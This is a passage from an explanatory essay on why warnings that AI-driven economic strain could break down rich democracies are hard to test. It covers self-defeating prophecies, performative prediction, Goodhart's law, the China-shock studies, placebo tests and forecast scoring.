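Some breakdowns may also give no such warning. A large enough shock can destabilise even a resilient society, and a small group of officers can plan a coup while public opinion and unemployment stay within their normal ranges.

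Political data are often too sparse for researchers to detect the signs even if they exist. Suppose researchers compare two periods of 20 years, and persistence rises from 0.5 to 0.7 between them. With one observation a year, the standard error of the difference is about 0.25, which is larger than the change itself. A survey held every two years would give only ten observations in each period. Monthly unemployment figures are more suitable, but researchers would first have to remove seasonal patterns and long-term trends, because otherwise a steady decline can look like slow recovery.

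### Public fears in Ukraine

Another possible sign is that different measures of distress begin to move together. *Dynamic and Thermodynamic Models of Adaptation* (Gorban, Tyukina and colleagues, 2021) reviews evidence for this from biology, medicine and finance. The research began with blood tests on newborn babies in Siberia. The levels of different fats were more closely correlated in babies born to migrant families in the Far North than in babies born in a milder climate. Later studies of people, animals and plants under stress often found that both correlation and variance rose, sometimes before obvious symptoms appeared.

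The review also describes a study of Ukrainian society in the years before the political and economic crisis of 2014. Researchers followed 19 common public fears and found that the total correlation between them rose by about 64 per cent and their variance by 29 per cent. This is the pattern one would expect if a society under stress behaved like the organisms in the other studies.

But the researchers already knew the crisis had happened when they looked for signs of it, which is the problem Boettiger and Hastings identified. Data from one country also can't show how often the same pattern appears without a crisis. A recession could make people more worried about their jobs, savings and children at the same time, and then end without any threat to the state. The events of 2014 depended too on decisions by Ukrainian and Russian leaders that a survey of public fears could not have predicted.

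Gorban and colleagues report that correlations can fall again when an organism is close to death, while variance continues to grow. If societies behave the same way, a fall in correlation could mean either recovery or a worsening crisis.

This approach does require fewer years of data than measuring recovery times, because researchers can compare many people or regions in the same year. They could check, for example, whether unemployment, distrust and low turnout have become more closely connected in regions exposed to AI than in similar regions elsewhere. A closer connection would be a reason to investigate those regions, but not to announce that a breakdown is coming.

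### A judgement for each kind of breakdown

The same sign can also mean different things for different outcomes, and a single index can't represent this. For example, if disappointed young people stop voting and lose interest in politics, mass unrest may become less likely, but a government that wants to weaken the courts may meet less resistance.

A government could instead use a causal map to choose its measures, test what would happen to its budget if the labour share fell, and then give a separate judgement on each kind of breakdown. An illustrative assessment might look like this:

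| Kind of breakdown | Direction of risk | Main reasons | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of democratic checks | Rising slowly | Fewer young people vote, and trust in courts is falling | Low |
| Collapse of basic state functions | Stable | Tax revenue is steady, and the budget could absorb a 5-point fall in the labour share | Moderate |
| Unconstitutional change of power | No clear change | Parties still accept election results, but few measures exist | Low |
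| Civil war | Stable at a very low level | No armed groups are organising, and political violence is rare | Moderate |

This is less convenient than a single score, but it lets ministers see where they need better evidence. If tax revenue fell sharply the following year, they would know which judgement to reconsider first.

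## Why can a warning not be judged simply by whether breakdown follows?

Suppose a government publishes an assessment that gives the country a 30 per cent chance of losing its working democratic checks within ten years. Ten years later, the courts, the press and the electoral commission work much as they did before. There are four possible explanations:

- **The warning was wrong.** The country was never in much danger.
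- **The risk was real but did not materialise.** A 30 per cent chance of breakdown leaves a 70 per cent chance of none.
- **Action averted the breakdown.** Parliament protected the courts or helped displaced workers, and this made the difference.
- **The breakdown is still to come.** The structural vulnerability remains, and no trigger event has arrived yet.

All four explanations fit the same ten years. Someone could tell a wrong warning from a lucky escape only by rerunning the decade many times and counting how often the checks failed. They would also have to rerun it without the government's measures to find out whether those measures mattered. The explanations can also overlap, since a government may halve a real risk and still need some luck to avoid breakdown.

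A breakdown doesn't prove that a warning was justified. Countries with only a 1 per cent risk of breakdown sometimes break down, and an alarming warning about one of them would then look right even though the risk was low.

Researchers can reduce the effect of luck by scoring many warnings together, as with hit rates and false alarm rates. But those scores don't measure how many breakdowns people prevented.

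### How much quiet years prove

Two theories can disagree sharply about a country's danger while both implying that most years will be quiet. In this illustrative case, one theory puts the annual chance of breakdown at 2 per cent and the other at 6 per cent. The difference matters a great deal to a government, because over twenty years the chance of at least one breakdown is 33 per cent under the first theory and 71 per cent under the second. Yet the chance of getting through any single year is 98 per cent under one and 94 per cent under the other, so a quiet year is only slightly better evidence for the first. After *n* quiet years, the evidence favours the lower risk by:

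*(0.98 / 0.94)<sup>n</sup> to 1*

About 55 years without a breakdown would favour an annual risk of 2 per cent over one of 6 per cent by ten to one. A country with the lower risk has about a 33 per cent chance of going that long without a breakdown, compared with 3.3 per cent for a country with the higher risk. A single breakdown favours the higher risk by three to one, so if one came after 26 years without any, the evidence would be back to roughly even.

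A second calculation asks which risks a quiet record can rule out. If the annual risk is *p*, the chance of *n* quiet years in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>. Statisticians commonly reject any value of *p* that would make such a run less than 5 per cent likely. The highest value that survives is roughly:

*3 / n*

This is called the rule of three. Thirty years without a breakdown are still consistent with an annual risk of about 10 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The rule is too rough for very short periods, so the table uses the exact formula.

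| Quiet years | Evidence for a 2 per cent risk over a 6 per cent risk | Highest annual risk not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.2 to 1 | 53 per cent |
| 10 | 1.5 to 1 | 26 per cent |
| 30 | 3.5 to 1 | 10 per cent |
| 55 | 10 to 1 | 5 per cent |
| 80 | 28 to 1 | 4 per cent |

OpenAI released ChatGPT just under four years ago. We can infer almost nothing from those years alone about whether generative AI has made rich democracies more fragile.

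Longer records can mislead for a different reason. Both calculations assume that the risk stays the same from year to year, whereas people who warn about structural risk usually think it is growing. If a country's annual risk climbed steadily from 0.2 to 6 per cent over thirty years, it would still have a 39 per cent chance of avoiding a breakdown throughout, and its record would then look most reassuring when the risk was highest.

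Combining countries produces evidence faster, since eleven countries provide 55 country-years in five years. But rich democracies go through the same recessions and use many of the same AI models, so those 55 country-years amount to fewer than 55 separate tests.

### Warnings that defeat themselves

*The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, a 1936 article by the sociologist Robert Merton, describes the self-defeating prediction, which proves false because people respond to it. Econlib, an online economics library, gives the example of twentieth-century warnings that population growth would cause mass starvation. These warnings helped to spur advances in farming that made the famine unlikely. How much credit they deserve is debatable, because plant breeders were already working on better wheat in the 1940s, before the most famous warnings appeared in the late 1960s.

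*Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026) introduces the problem with a simpler case, which the philosopher Roger Buck described in 1963. An economist predicts a glut of wheat and a sharp fall in its price. Farmers believe the forecast and use their land for something else, so the glut never comes and the price may even rise a little. Harel distinguishes a theory from the predictions people derive from it, so the economist's theory of how supply affects prices may be sound even though his prediction failed. For Buck, one mark of such a prediction is that it would have turned out differently if it had stayed private, but nobody can observe that other outcome for the wheat forecast or for a political warning.

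Preventive action can make a warning system's record look much worse. In a hypothetical group of 100 countries that receive a warning, 30 would break down if nobody did anything. Governments act on the warnings and prevent 15 of those breakdowns. An observer now counts 15 correct warnings and 85 apparent false alarms, but cannot tell from the count which of the 85 countries were the 15 rescued by government action and which were the 70 that would have been fine anyway. The share of warnings that come true has fallen from 30 to 15 per cent because governments used the warnings to prevent breakdowns. If they had prevented every breakdown, all 100 warnings would look false.

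Comparing countries that received a warning with countries that did not could be just as misleading. If 5 per cent of the countries without a warning break down, and action cuts the rate among the warned countries from 30 to 5 per cent, the two groups will look equally safe. A researcher might conclude that the warnings contained no information.

Doctors face the same conflict between accuracy and purpose. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) points out that people often predict a disease in order to prevent it. If a heart specialist's patients took her advice and had fewer heart attacks than she had predicted, nobody would call her incompetent for that.

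In *Performative Prediction*, the computer scientists Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) give the problem a mathematical form. They call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it aims to predict. Developers who overlook this influence can make a warning system worse when they retrain it on new data. For example, governments might respond to warnings about falling youth employment by helping young people, and few of their countries would then break down. Developers who retrained the system on data from those years could wrongly infer that falling youth employment is harmless, and the next country in the same position would get no warning and take no action.

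### Allowing for people's reactions

A forecaster could try to include the reaction in the forecast. Suppose a country's risk of breakdown is 30 per cent without a warning, and every 10 points of announced risk prompt enough action to lower the real risk by 5 points:

*Actual risk = 30 − 0.5 × announced risk*

If the forecaster announces 30 per cent, the actual risk falls to 15 per cent and the forecast is wrong. If she announces 20 per cent, the actual risk is also 20 per cent. Mathematicians call such a value a *fixed point*. Retraining can also lead a system there from a forecast of 30 per cent, moving it to 15, then 22.5, then about 19, until it settles at 20. Perdomo and colleagues worked out general conditions under which retraining settles where forecasts match the outcomes that follow from acting on them.

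In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern claimed that accurate public forecasts of the economy were generally impossible because people would react to them. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, replied that a correct public forecast exists if the outcome stays within limits and changes smoothly with the forecast. Herbert Simon reached a similar result for election polls in the same year.

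Finding that forecast is much harder than proving it exists. Palacio-Vera (2023) notes in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that the forecaster would need to know exactly how people will respond, including how far they will believe her. If ministers in the example reacted only half as strongly, the correct announcement would be 24 per cent instead of 20. Jordan (1980) showed in *On the predictability of economic events* that even in a well-behaved model economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

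An action threshold can also leave the forecaster with no correct number to announce, because the response jumps instead of changing smoothly. Suppose the government acts only if the announced risk is 20 per cent or more, and its measures cut the real risk from 30 to 15 per cent. Any announcement below 20 per cent is then too low, because the real risk stays at 30, and any announcement of 20 or more is too high, because the real risk falls to 15.

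*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that a forecaster can get round this problem by choosing between announcements at random. In the threshold example, she could announce just under 20 per cent a third of the time and exactly 20 per cent the rest. The average risk would then be 20 per cent, in line with the announcements. She doesn't need to know in advance how people react, because she can learn from repeated rounds of forecasts and outcomes. But the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes about four times as many. Rich democracies have too few breakdowns for that, and ministers would be unlikely to accept a warning chosen at random.

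Perdomo also shows that a forecast can match the outcomes perfectly on average and still be of little use. In his example, the forecast itself changes how likely an event is, bringing the probability almost exactly to the figure the forecaster gives. If she says 50 per cent, the event happens about half the time, so her forecasts look reliable, but nobody can tell from them when it will occur. If she says zero, it happens only 1 per cent of the time. Everyone would prefer the second forecast if the event were a civil war. Researchers who judge a warning only by how well it matches the outcome leave out its effect on whether the event happens, which matters most.

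### The millennium bug

People still argue about whether warnings about the year 2000 computer bug prevented the failures they described. Many older programs stored years as two digits, so they might treat 2000 as 1900. During the 1990s, engineers warned that this could disrupt banks, power stations and hospitals when the date changed. By common estimates, governments and companies around the world spent hundreds of billions of dollars checking and replacing software, but then very little went wrong. One of the more serious failures was in Sheffield, England, where a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women. More than 150 of them received incorrect estimates of the chance that their baby had Down's syndrome.

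Sceptics point out that some countries, such as Italy and South Korea, prepared much less for the Y2K bug than the United States or Britain and also had few problems. The Australian economist John Quiggin argued in *The Y2K Scare* (2005) that governments in English-speaking countries had treated a wide range of mostly minor faults as one critical problem. Defenders of the effort reply that countries which prepared less also depended less on old software and benefited from repairs suppliers had already made for customers elsewhere. Programmers had also found real faults, because they could set a system's clock forward, watch it fail and fix it.

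Both sides may be partly right. Engineers probably prevented some serious failures, but many organisations paid to replace systems they could have repaired cheaply after a failure.

The millennium bug should have been an easy case to judge. The main danger had a date, so within weeks hardly anyone could claim that the major failure was still to come. Luck also played little part, because a program either handled the new year correctly or didn't. That left only two of the four explanations, that the warning was wrong or that action worked, and people still disagree about how much weight to give each. A warning about a country's democratic checks is harder to judge because it has no such date, and nobody can test a parliament in advance the way programmers could test software by setting a computer's clock forward.

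### Warnings that provoke the crisis

A warning can also bring about what it warns of. Merton called this a *self-fulfilling prophecy*, and his best-known example is a sound bank that fails because of a rumour. Customers who hear that the bank is in trouble rush to withdraw their money, and no bank keeps enough cash to pay everyone at once. The rumour was false when it started, but anyone who judged it by the outcome would conclude it had been true.

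Palacio-Vera explains self-defeating and self-fulfilling predictions by how people respond to each other. Forecasts tend to be self-defeating among "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, like drivers who avoid a road because they expect everyone else to use it. Forecasts tend to be self-fulfilling among "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, like customers in a bank run. If nearly everyone is a tracker and believes the forecaster, publishing a forecast can make it come true even if it would have been wrong had she kept it private.

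A warning of political crisis can help cause one, because many of the people involved may react to it. In Kuran's account of revolutions, people join a protest once they see enough others protesting, and an official warning of unrest might convince some of them that many others are ready. Investors who read that a state may soon struggle to pay for basic services may demand a higher interest rate on its debt. If the government owes as much as the country earns in a year, each extra percentage point eventually costs it 1 per cent of national income annually, which leaves less for those services. A leader could also use a warning of civil war as an excuse to take emergency powers, which would weaken democratic checks.

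Predicting that AI will destroy jobs may itself do some harm of this kind, since the Vienna research found that believing the prediction makes people less satisfied with democracy. That falls far short of causing a breakdown, and silence also does harm, because people can't prepare for a danger that nobody mentions.

The breakdowns that warnings prevent and those they provoke can partly cancel out in the total. In the same 100 countries, 30 breakdowns are expected without warnings. If action prevents 15 of them but publicity causes 10 in countries that would otherwise have stayed calm, 25 countries break down. The total falls by only 5, although the warnings changed the outcome in 25 countries.

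### When old patterns stop holding

Forecasters who can't wait for breakdowns often rely on patterns in past data. The economist Robert Lucas set out the main objection in 1976. As *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) summarises it, people's rules of behaviour depend on the policies in force. In the 1960s, for example, many economists thought governments could keep unemployment low by accepting somewhat higher inflation, because one had usually risen when the other fell. In the 1970s people came to expect inflation and built it into their wage demands, and unemployment and inflation rose together.

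The *Lucas critique*, the argument in economics that a pattern observed under one policy may not hold under another, also applies to political warnings. Suppose breakdown became twice as likely in the past when youth unemployment passed 20 per cent. That pattern comes from years when unemployed young people received little help. If a government now promises them a guaranteed income whenever unemployment reaches that level, they may react differently even before the first payment. A warning based on the old pattern could then be wrong even if researchers had measured the pattern correctly.

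*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, June 2026) shows how much reactions to a policy can matter. It models households, firms, a government and foreign owners of AI to see which taxes would reach the profits from automation. The simulated people and firms mostly follow fixed rules, which Wossnig admits invites the Lucas critique that people change their behaviour when policy changes. At first, the model implied that a country could tax the profits of foreign AI companies wherever their servers were. When he let the foreign owner choose where to record its profits, the country lost some of that revenue, so he had to add rules against tax avoidance to his recommendations.

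Wossnig considers another limitation, which he calls "a moving structure", even deeper. The Lucas critique is about people changing their behaviour when policy changes. Wossnig worries that AI may also change what a firm is, how it produces value and what workers do, while models still use estimates from the economy before that change. The studies of robots and radical voting have the same weakness as a guide to AI.

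A failed forecast is hard to interpret when it depends on uncertain assumptions. Wossnig's simulation produces unemployment of 10 to 20 per cent under some assumptions about new kinds of work. But he also assumes the pace of automation, and he describes the speed at which lost work turns into unemployment as the model's least certain number. If unemployment stayed at 5 per cent, the model's mechanism might be wrong, or AI might have spread more slowly than he assumed. He therefore offers the model as a way of reasoning about what would follow from given conditions, not as a prediction.

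One suggested improvement is to replace fixed rules with simulated people controlled by language models. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* argues that this makes a simulation less vulnerable to the Lucas critique, because such agents can reason about a new situation. This may help when policy changes, but it helps less when the structure of the economy is itself changing, because language models learn mostly from what people wrote before the change. The paper also acknowledges that many AI simulations reproduce human behaviour poorly.

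### Indicators that become targets

An indicator can also lose its meaning when people start to manage it. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed that statistical patterns tend to collapse once officials use them for control. *Goodhart's law* now usually has the broader meaning that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

To adopt the euro, countries were supposed to keep their budget deficits to 3 per cent of GDP or less, partly as a sign that their finances were sound. Greece joined in 2001 after reporting that it had met the limit. In 2004 it admitted that its deficit had been above 3 per cent since 1999, and by 2010 it needed emergency loans. The limit had given the government a reason to report a lower deficit, and anyone who relied on the reported figure would have underestimated the danger.

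Indicators of strain from AI would be open to similar pressure, especially if crossing an action threshold cost somebody money. If a fall in junior vacancies triggered a tax on automation, firms could advertise jobs they didn't intend to fill. A ministry could lower the official youth unemployment rate without creating any jobs. Suppose 15 of every 100 young people in the workforce are unemployed, and the ministry sends 5 of those 15 on full-time courses. If statisticians no longer count those 5 in the workforce, the official rate falls from 15 to about 10.5 per cent, whether or not the courses are useful.

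Goodhart's law makes it harder to show that action averted a breakdown. When an indicator improves after a warning, ministers may have reduced the vulnerability or merely improved the indicator. A period without a breakdown would seem to confirm their success, even if the breakdown was still to come.

### "We prevented it" and "not yet"

A sound warning can appear to fail for so many reasons that a forecaster can always find an excuse. The forecaster can claim to have been right if breakdown follows, and otherwise say that the government prevented it or that it hasn't happened yet. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that a scientific theory must rule something out, so that an observation could refute it. A warning defended with these excuses rules out nothing. If it is equally compatible with every outcome, it also can't gain support from any of them, because, as the calculation for quiet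 years shows, evidence can favour one theory over another only if the theories give different chances of what happened.

Either defence may be true, but each commits the forecaster to a claim that others can check. "We prevented it" implies that somebody acted early enough and on a large enough scale to make a difference. If parliament only held a debate and commissioned a report, that defence is hard to believe.

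"Not yet" should also lower the forecaster's estimate as time passes. Suppose that in 2026 she gives a 50 per cent chance of breakdown by 2036, spread evenly over the ten years, and a 50 per cent chance that it will never happen. If nothing has happened by 2031, half of the first 50 points have gone, leaving 25 for a later breakdown and 50 for none. Her estimate should now be:

*25 / (25 + 50) = 33 per cent*

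If the forecaster still says 50 per cent in 2031, she needs new evidence that the danger has grown. Moving the deadline to 2041 without such evidence just keeps her forecast from being proved wrong.

Sceptics can protect their own view in the same way. After a quiet decade, they can say that the danger never existed and the government wasted its money. If a breakdown does follow, they can blame an unusually reckless leader or a recession nobody could have foreseen. To learn anything from the outcome, a minister would have to ask both sides beforehand what evidence, by what date, would change their minds.

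## What tests of a warning remain when no breakdown has occurred?

It could take about 55 years without a breakdown to tell a low annual risk of one from a moderate risk. In the meantime, researchers can test the steps that are supposed to lead to a breakdown, because most of them happen often enough to measure. A warning that fails these tests is less credible. Passing them strengthens the evidence that AI is causing a certain kind of strain, but not the evidence that such strain ends in breakdown.

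### One link at a time

Suppose someone warns that AI will keep young people out of office jobs, that they will lose trust in the government, and that they will then stop voting. Researchers can check each step, using payroll data on hiring every month, surveys of trust every year or two, and turnout at elections every few years. If junior hiring stayed low for several years and trust did not change among the young people affected, the claim that losing access to these jobs reduces trust would be in doubt, whether or not a political breakdown followed.

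Several strong links can still add up to a weak effect. In this illustrative case, 10 of every 100 young people in a region miss out on an office job. Each of them becomes 20 percentage points more likely to distrust the government, and distrust makes a person 30 points less likely to vote. Turnout among young people then falls by:

*0.10 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.006*

That is 0.6 percentage points, which would be hard to notice in an election result. Researchers should therefore also compare turnout directly with exposure to AI. This comparison could show a bigger effect than the links imply, for example if the parents and friends of jobless graduates also lose trust.

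The links measured so far also come from different places. The evidence on robots and radical voting is from Western Europe, and the evidence on turnout is from American counties. Joining them into one chain assumes that Western European and American voters react alike.

### Chen's conditions for 2028

Chen, who modelled rapid AI adoption, says readers should take his crisis scenario less seriously if the four conditions he lists all hold by 2028.

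| Condition | How measurable it is |
|---|---|
| Wages in AI-exposed occupations grow at least as fast as the average | Well, once Chen fixes the list of exposed occupations |
| New jobs that complement AI appear as fast as new jobs did in earlier waves of automation | Poorly, because the United States revises its official list of occupations only about once a decade, and Chen gives no figure for the earlier rate |
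| AI lowers major consumer prices by more than it holds down wages, so the median household's real income rises | Partly, because statisticians publish real incomes but can't easily isolate AI's effect on prices |
| Defaults and borrowing costs do not rise in the AI-exposed parts of the private credit and mortgage markets | Well for mortgages, but poorly for private loans, whose lenders disclose little |

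The first condition is the easiest to measure, but it favours Chen's warning. If wages in exposed occupations kept lagging as they did before generative AI, the condition would fail in 2028 even if AI had no effect on them. A fairer version would compare wages in these occupations with their earlier trend.

The fourth condition sets no threshold for the rise in defaults. Chen is more precise in his separate list of eleven predictions. For example, his mortgage prediction fails if borrowers with very high credit scores in technology cities are no more likely than the national average to fall 90 days behind on their payments. An official with access to credit records could check this quickly.

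Requiring all four conditions to hold also makes the scenario hard to disconfirm. Suppose the scenario is wrong, and each condition then has an independent 70 per cent chance of being met. The chance that all four are met is:

*0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.24*

On these illustrative numbers, a wrong scenario would survive testing about three times in four. Chen also says the crisis is under way if exposed workers' wages fall and lenders start to reprice loans to AI-exposed businesses, but an ordinary slump in the technology industry could cause both.

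None of the four conditions concerns politics, so a democracy might cope with the economic damage even if all of them failed. A flawed list with dates is still better than no list, because critics can point out its flaws now instead of arguing about them in 2028.

### Chinese imports and American elections

Researchers can also build a warning from one economic transition and test it on another. The best-studied candidate is the "China shock", the surge of Chinese goods that raised China's share of world manufacturing exports from 4.8 per cent in 2000 to 15.1 per cent in 2010.

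Autor, Dorn and colleagues studied the effect of Chinese imports on American politics in *Importing Political Polarization?* (2020). They divided the country into commuting zones, groups of counties that share a labour market. For each zone, they took the growth of Chinese imports in each industry and weighted it by the industry's share of local jobs, much as the robot studies did. American demand could also have increased imports, so they used China's exports to eight other rich countries to isolate the part due to changes in China. They then matched the zones to 432 congressional districts.

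From 2002 to 2010, Chinese imports grew by an average of 0.71 per cent of the American market in a zone's industries. The rise was 0.49 percentage points larger in a district at the 75th percentile of exposure than in one at the 25th.

Earlier research had found that the most exposed areas lost more jobs, claimed more government benefits and collected less local tax. These findings are useful evidence for the early links in two of the chains by which AI might weaken institutions. Autor and colleagues also found political changes. People in more exposed areas watched more Fox News, a conservative channel. Strongly left-wing and strongly right-wing donors there gave more money to campaigns, but moderate donors did not. Districts in these areas were more likely to elect a Republican in every congressional election from 2010 to 2016. The economists call their evidence "strong though not definitive".

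A forecaster who knew only the research on robots would have been broadly correct about the shift to the right but missed other political effects of import competition. Conservative Republicans gained in exposed counties with a white majority, liberal Democrats gained in those where minorities formed the majority, and moderate Democrats lost ground in both. The forecaster would also have been wrong to predict lower turnout, because robots reduced turnout in American counties but import competition did not.

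The result would also have depended on which outcome was tested. Exposure had little effect on the Republican share of the congressional vote, and in some years reduced it, because Republicans gained votes in competitive districts while Democrats gained them in safe ones. A test based on seats would have confirmed the warning even though one based on vote share might have rejected it, so the forecaster has to choose between these outcomes beforehand.

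It is difficult to test a warning model honestly on a past event. A researcher can leave the China shock out of the model's data, but she already knows how it turned out and may design the model accordingly.

### The European evidence

The European evidence is less certain. Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig found that Chinese imports moved politics towards nationalism in 15 Western European countries. Park (2026), in *Shift-Share Designs in Political Science*, reconstructed their data for 2001 to 2007 and ran a stricter analysis.

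With roughly the original method, the link was clear. But some industries in some countries always have larger import figures than others, often because the calculation divides by employment and they employ few people. When Park averaged the results by region and allowed for these lasting differences, the estimated effect on one measure of nationalism went from 0.65 (standard error about 0.2) to 3.6 (standard error 11). The second estimate is so uncertain that it is compatible with a large effect in either direction.

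This removes support for the finding without showing that imports had no effect. After the adjustment, the American import figures meant to isolate China's role hardly predicted the European ones, so the test had little power to detect an effect. Park saw the exercise as a lesson in statistical method, not a reversal of the original conclusion. He died in December 2025 before finishing the manuscript. Its text attributes the loss of support to both the adjustment and a new way of calculating standard errors, but its results table points only to the adjustment.

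The robot studies by Colantone, Stanig and their colleague use the same kind of exposure measure. Park did not reanalyse them, so the link between robots and radical voting still stands, but it should undergo the same checks before a government relies on it for AI.

### The 47 per cent estimate

Forecasts about automation are also now old enough to check. Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, estimated that about 47 per cent of American employment was at risk from computerisation. Machine learning experts first judged, for each of 70 occupations, whether computers could do all the work. A statistical model then used nine measures of skill to extend those judgements to 702 occupations.

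ITIF's *Oops the Predicted 47 Percent of Job Loss From AI Didn't Happen* (2022) compares the scores with changes in employment between 2013 and the end of 2021. ITIF is a Washington think tank that generally favours new technology. Employment of insurance underwriters, rated among the most at risk, rose by 16.4 per cent, while employment of recreational therapists, rated the safest, fell by 8.9 per cent. Across all occupations, higher risk went with slightly worse job growth. The correlation was 0.26, so the scores accounted for roughly 7 per cent (0.26 squared) of the differences in growth. Between 2013 and 2018, the scores added nothing useful to an older, simpler measure of how routine an occupation's tasks were.

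The comparison weakens the estimate but doesn't strictly refute it. Frey and Osborne were judging what computers might become able to do over "perhaps a decade or two", not how many people would lose their jobs. Defenders could say in 2021 that the second decade had barely begun, or that the pandemic had distorted employment. Frey and Osborne could have prevented much of this argument by naming a date and an amount of job loss that would have counted against their estimate.

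Even a successful indicator might not apply to today's AI. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, scored about 19,000 work tasks on features such as how much digital data exists for training AI to do them. Management, science and engineering were the most exposed, and maintenance, farming and construction the least. These scores were negatively correlated with Frey and Osborne's. If an indicator had correctly identified the workers at risk in 2013, a labour ministry still using it could now be watching the wrong people. Schaal's index may also identify the wrong workers, since AI models did the scoring and he has not yet tested it against later changes in employment.

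### Pooling regions and countries

Pooling countries shortens the 55-year wait. With 20 independent countries, it falls to:

*55 / 20 = 2.75 years*

But countries that share recessions and AI models are not independent, and a standard formula shows roughly how much this matters. If *n* countries' outcomes all have a correlation of *r* with each other, they are worth this many independent countries:

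*n / (1 + (n − 1) r)*

With an illustrative correlation of 0.3, 20 countries provide about as much information as 3 independent ones. The wait goes back up from under three years to about 18, and adding another 20 similar countries would hardly shorten it.

The original European method used 3,006 district results, but two districts full of textile mills face the same surge in Chinese textile imports, so they do not provide two separate tests. Park counted the industry shocks instead and found that they were equivalent to about 58 independent shocks.

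Regional comparisons also miss any effect that AI has on all regions equally. Suppose trust in government falls by 6 points in regions highly exposed to AI and by 4 points in the rest. The comparison attributes only the 2-point difference to exposure. The other 4 points might come from a recession, or from people everywhere reading that AI will take their jobs, and researchers can't tell which from the comparison. Breakdown is also usually national. Researchers can compare hiring in Bavaria and Saxony, but both states depend on the same federal constitutional court.

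### Placebo tests

A placebo test checks whether an indicator appears to predict something it should not be able to. If AI exposure correlates with changes that happened before the AI existed, it is probably measuring something else.

Chen ran such a test and found the earlier lag in wages. For each additional point on his exposure score, wages grew 6.5 percentage points less between 2019 and 2023, but they had already grown 3.9 points less between 2015 and 2019. That leaves 2.7 points that AI might explain. The 95 per cent range for this figure runs from a slowdown of 6.2 points to a gain of 0.8. He suggests that the earlier gap arose partly because well-paid occupations tend to get smaller percentage rises.

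Lund and colleagues describe a more alarming result from a 2025 study that updated exposure scores as AI improved and linked them to an American household survey. Between the winters of 2022–23 and 2024–25, a 10-point increase in exposure was associated with a fall in employment of 5.6 to 8.5 percentage points. This is hard to reconcile with payroll data in which employment grew even in the most exposed occupations. Running the same comparison on two winters before ChatGPT would help to show whether employment in the more exposed occupations was already falling.

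Passing a weak placebo test can mean little. Park checked whether the import shocks were related to seven earlier features of European regions, such as their shares of foreign-born people and highly skilled workers. None showed a reliable relationship, but most of the estimates were so imprecise that the tests could have missed quite large relationships. An eighth test, on the initial size of industries, failed. Park thought this might be because his employment figures began in 1999, when Chinese trade was already growing. Tests also sometimes fail by chance, about one time in twenty under the usual standard.

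To test a political warning, analysts could check whether AI exposure also correlates with turnout in elections before 2022, or with a loss of trust among pensioners. If either correlation is as strong as the one with young people's disillusionment today, changes in hiring are unlikely to be the main cause of that disillusionment.

### Near misses and recorded interventions

Airlines learn from near collisions because actual collisions are too rare to teach them much. Democracies also have near misses. On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Within three hours, legislators had got into the building, some by climbing the fence, and voted 190 to 0 to end martial law. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April.

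Researchers can learn from a near miss which safeguards held and how narrowly. They can also gather evidence faster by counting near misses, provided they define them beforehand. The 55-year figure comes from comparing annual breakdown risks of 2 and 6 per cent. If near misses were ten times as common as breakdowns, the two theories would imply annual near-miss rates of 20 and 60 per cent, and just over three years without a near miss would favour the lower rate by ten to one.

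Counting near misses to test a warning assumes a fixed ratio between near misses and breakdowns, which nobody has established. A country with strong courts may have more near misses because its courts stop attempts that would succeed elsewhere, so the count would make the safer country look more dangerous. The South Korean case also had no obvious connection with automation, so it is evidence about safeguards rather than AI.

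Records of what governments did can help show whether action worked. Suppose a government gives training money to every region where junior hiring has fallen by at least 15 per cent. Regions with falls of 14 and 16 per cent will be much alike, except that only the latter get the money. If young people's employment then recovers faster in regions just above the cut-off than in those just below it, the money probably helped. Officials could also introduce a scheme in randomly chosen regions first, which would give a cleaner comparison but would be harder to defend to the regions that had to wait.

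The size of a measure also affects whether it can be credited with preventing a crisis. In Chen's model, government transfers fully avert the crisis only if they keep pace with the fall in the labour share throughout. If the labour share had fallen by 5 per cent of national income and new transfers came to 0.5 per cent, ministers could not cite the model as evidence that they had prevented the crisis.

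### Scoring short-range forecasts

Forecasters can also build up a record on questions that resolve within a year or so. The usual measure is the Brier score, named after the American meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the average of:

*(forecast probability − outcome)²*

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80 per cent chance that youth unemployment in Munich will be higher a year from now. She scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, if it is higher and 0.64 if it is not. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25 every time.

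Lower scores are better under this rule, and exaggerating raises a forecaster's expected score. If she believes the chance is 80 per cent and says so, her expected score is 0.16. If she says 100 per cent to get attention, it rises to 0.20.

The Brier score is much less useful for rare events. The illustrative warning system, with a hit rate of 80 per cent and a false alarm rate of 20 per cent, could put the risk at about 7.5 per cent when it gives a warning and 0.5 per cent otherwise. It would score about 0.0188, while always forecasting the 2 per cent base rate would score 0.0196. The system separates dangerous cases from safe ones quite well, yet its score is only about 4 per cent better. Forecasters should therefore be scored mainly on questions with real uncertainty, such as whether income tax receipts will fall or a governing party will lose a regional election.

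A forecaster's good record on such questions is a reason to listen to her about next year's tax receipts. It is much weaker evidence that she can judge whether a parliament would survive a ten-year slump, because none of her scored questions involved a slump that long.

### From strain to breakdown

The final step stays uncertain however well the earlier ones are tested. Suppose the tests justify an 80 per cent chance that AI will cause severe economic and political strain. If the chance of breakdown under such strain could be anywhere from 1 to 20 per cent, the overall risk is between:

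*0.8 × 0.01 = 0.8 per cent, and 0.8 × 0.20 = 16 per cent*

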